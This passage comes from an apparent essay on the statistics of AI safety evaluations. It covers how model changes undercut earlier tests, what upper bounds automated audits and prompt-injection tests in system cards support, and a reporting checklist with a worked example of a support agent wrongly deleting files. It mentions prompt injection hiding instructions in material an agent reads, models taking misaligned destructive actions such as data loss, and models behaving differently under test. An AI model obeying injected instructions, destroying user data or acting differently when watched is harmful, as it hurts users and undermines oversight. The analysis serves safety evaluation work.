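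AI developers often change their systems around the time of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports on the final snapshots of the models unless it states otherwise. The card describes some weaker responses about suicide and child safety, which Anthropic largely addressed by changing the instructions given to the model on claude.ai. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it because one of Fable 5's safeguards had changed. Such changes may well make a system safer, but earlier test results apply to the changed system only if the evaluator can justify assuming that the change did no harm.

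Zhao and colleagues calculate what this assumption is worth. Suppose the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The result for the new version depends on the assessor's confidence that it is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
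| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from the start. This is because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal, but has stated confidence in the new version only relative to the old one.

Testing the change itself takes as many tasks as testing a new system. The new version's failure rate can exceed the old one's by at most the share of tasks on which only the new version fails. To show that this share is below one in 10,000, the evaluator needs 30,000 tasks without such a failure. The evaluator can reuse the old version's tasks instead of writing new ones, provided that the developer did not use the old results to adjust the new version.

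### What recent system cards support

AI companies publish *system cards*, reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, one model probed the model under test and another scored its behaviour on about 30 measures. With about two trials per task, this design is much closer to Design B than to Design A.

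If some kind of misconduct appeared in none of the sessions, the record would support these upper bounds:

| What the evaluator counts | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions, assuming all are independent | 2,300 | 0.13% |
| Scenarios | 1,150 | 0.26% |
| Scenarios, with bounds on all 30 measures holding together | 1,150 | 0.56% |
| Themes, if the scenarios came from 50 | 50 | 5.8% |

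Repetition can change the bound by at most a factor of two. The choice of scenarios matters much more. People wrote them to investigate possible misconduct, so the bounds apply to similar scenarios, not to ordinary requests. The audit is well suited to finding bad behaviour and comparing models, but showing that the chance of any failure in a million uses is at most 5% would take about 50,000 times as many independent scenarios, drawn from real use.

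Tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, use more repetition. Digital Applied (2026), in an article on the Fable 5 card, reports that 0.41% of attacks on the model in coding tasks succeeded, with 200 attempts per scenario. If the attempts were independent and all scenarios were equally vulnerable, an attacker would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios. That figure would be only 0.41% if attacks always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the rest. A reader therefore also needs to know the number of scenarios and how the successes were distributed among them. The attacks were adaptive, meaning attackers could learn from earlier attempts, so attempts within a scenario are probably not independent.

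An attack success rate also has to be multiplied by the frequency of attacks to estimate how often breaches occur in use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of OpenAI's model, in 3.77% of test attempts, and explains that this is not the probability of a breach in use. If one request in 10,000 contained such an attack and the test attacks were typical, about four attacks per million requests would succeed.

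In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly less likely" to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss. Repeated runs of the same tasks can support this comparison, but the comparison does not give the chance of data loss per request, which a safety case would need.

Samples of real conversations come closest to the required evidence. Sheahan and Carroll ran a test on roughly 100,000 public conversations. If a model never gave a particular kind of bad reply in that test, the upper bound on the rate of such replies in similar conversations would be about 0.003%. That is low enough for a claim of one failure in 10,000, but nearly 600 times too high for the million-request target.

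### A reporting checklist

A safety report should give readers enough information to calculate the bound themselves. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) propose similar reporting for the related risk that the same training method will sometimes produce a bad model. They surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models. None of the models had a reported probability that a training run fails, and only three had results from more than one run.

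The proposed "recipe card" lists the required performance, the highest acceptable failure rate, and who chose them. It also gives the number of runs (including discarded ones), the number that fell short, and an upper bound on the failure probability. If the bound exceeds the acceptable rate, the card marks the claim as not established. Choi and colleagues ran each of their 36 training methods 59 times, which is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a method's failure probability is at most 5%, if every run succeeds.

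The same approach works for test tasks. The table lists what an evaluator should report, with entries for the support agent after Design B. The grading checks and the later update are hypothetical.

| Item | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Claim, and who set it | At most 1 request in 1,000 ends with a wrong file deleted, at 95% confidence; set by the company's safety team |
| Deployment covered | Requests from current customers; excludes customers who join later |
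| Source of the tasks | Random sample of last month's requests, with their files |
| Tasks, families and trials | 10,000 independently drawn tasks, no shared templates, one trial each |
| Stopping rule | 10,000 tasks, fixed before the test |
| Failures, by kind | 50 wrong deletions: 31 from linked folders, 12 from similar project names, 7 from other causes |
| Runs that ended early | None |
| Grading | A person checked every flagged run; the grader caught all 200 planted wrong deletions |
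| Assumptions beyond the data | No prior belief used; the agent resets between requests and does not behave differently in tests |
| Version tested, and changes since | Version 1.0; the company has since changed the instructions for linked folders |
| Estimate and upper bound | 0.5%, with an upper bound of 0.63% before any allowance for missed failures |
| Result | Claim not established for version 1.0; the changed version needs a new test |
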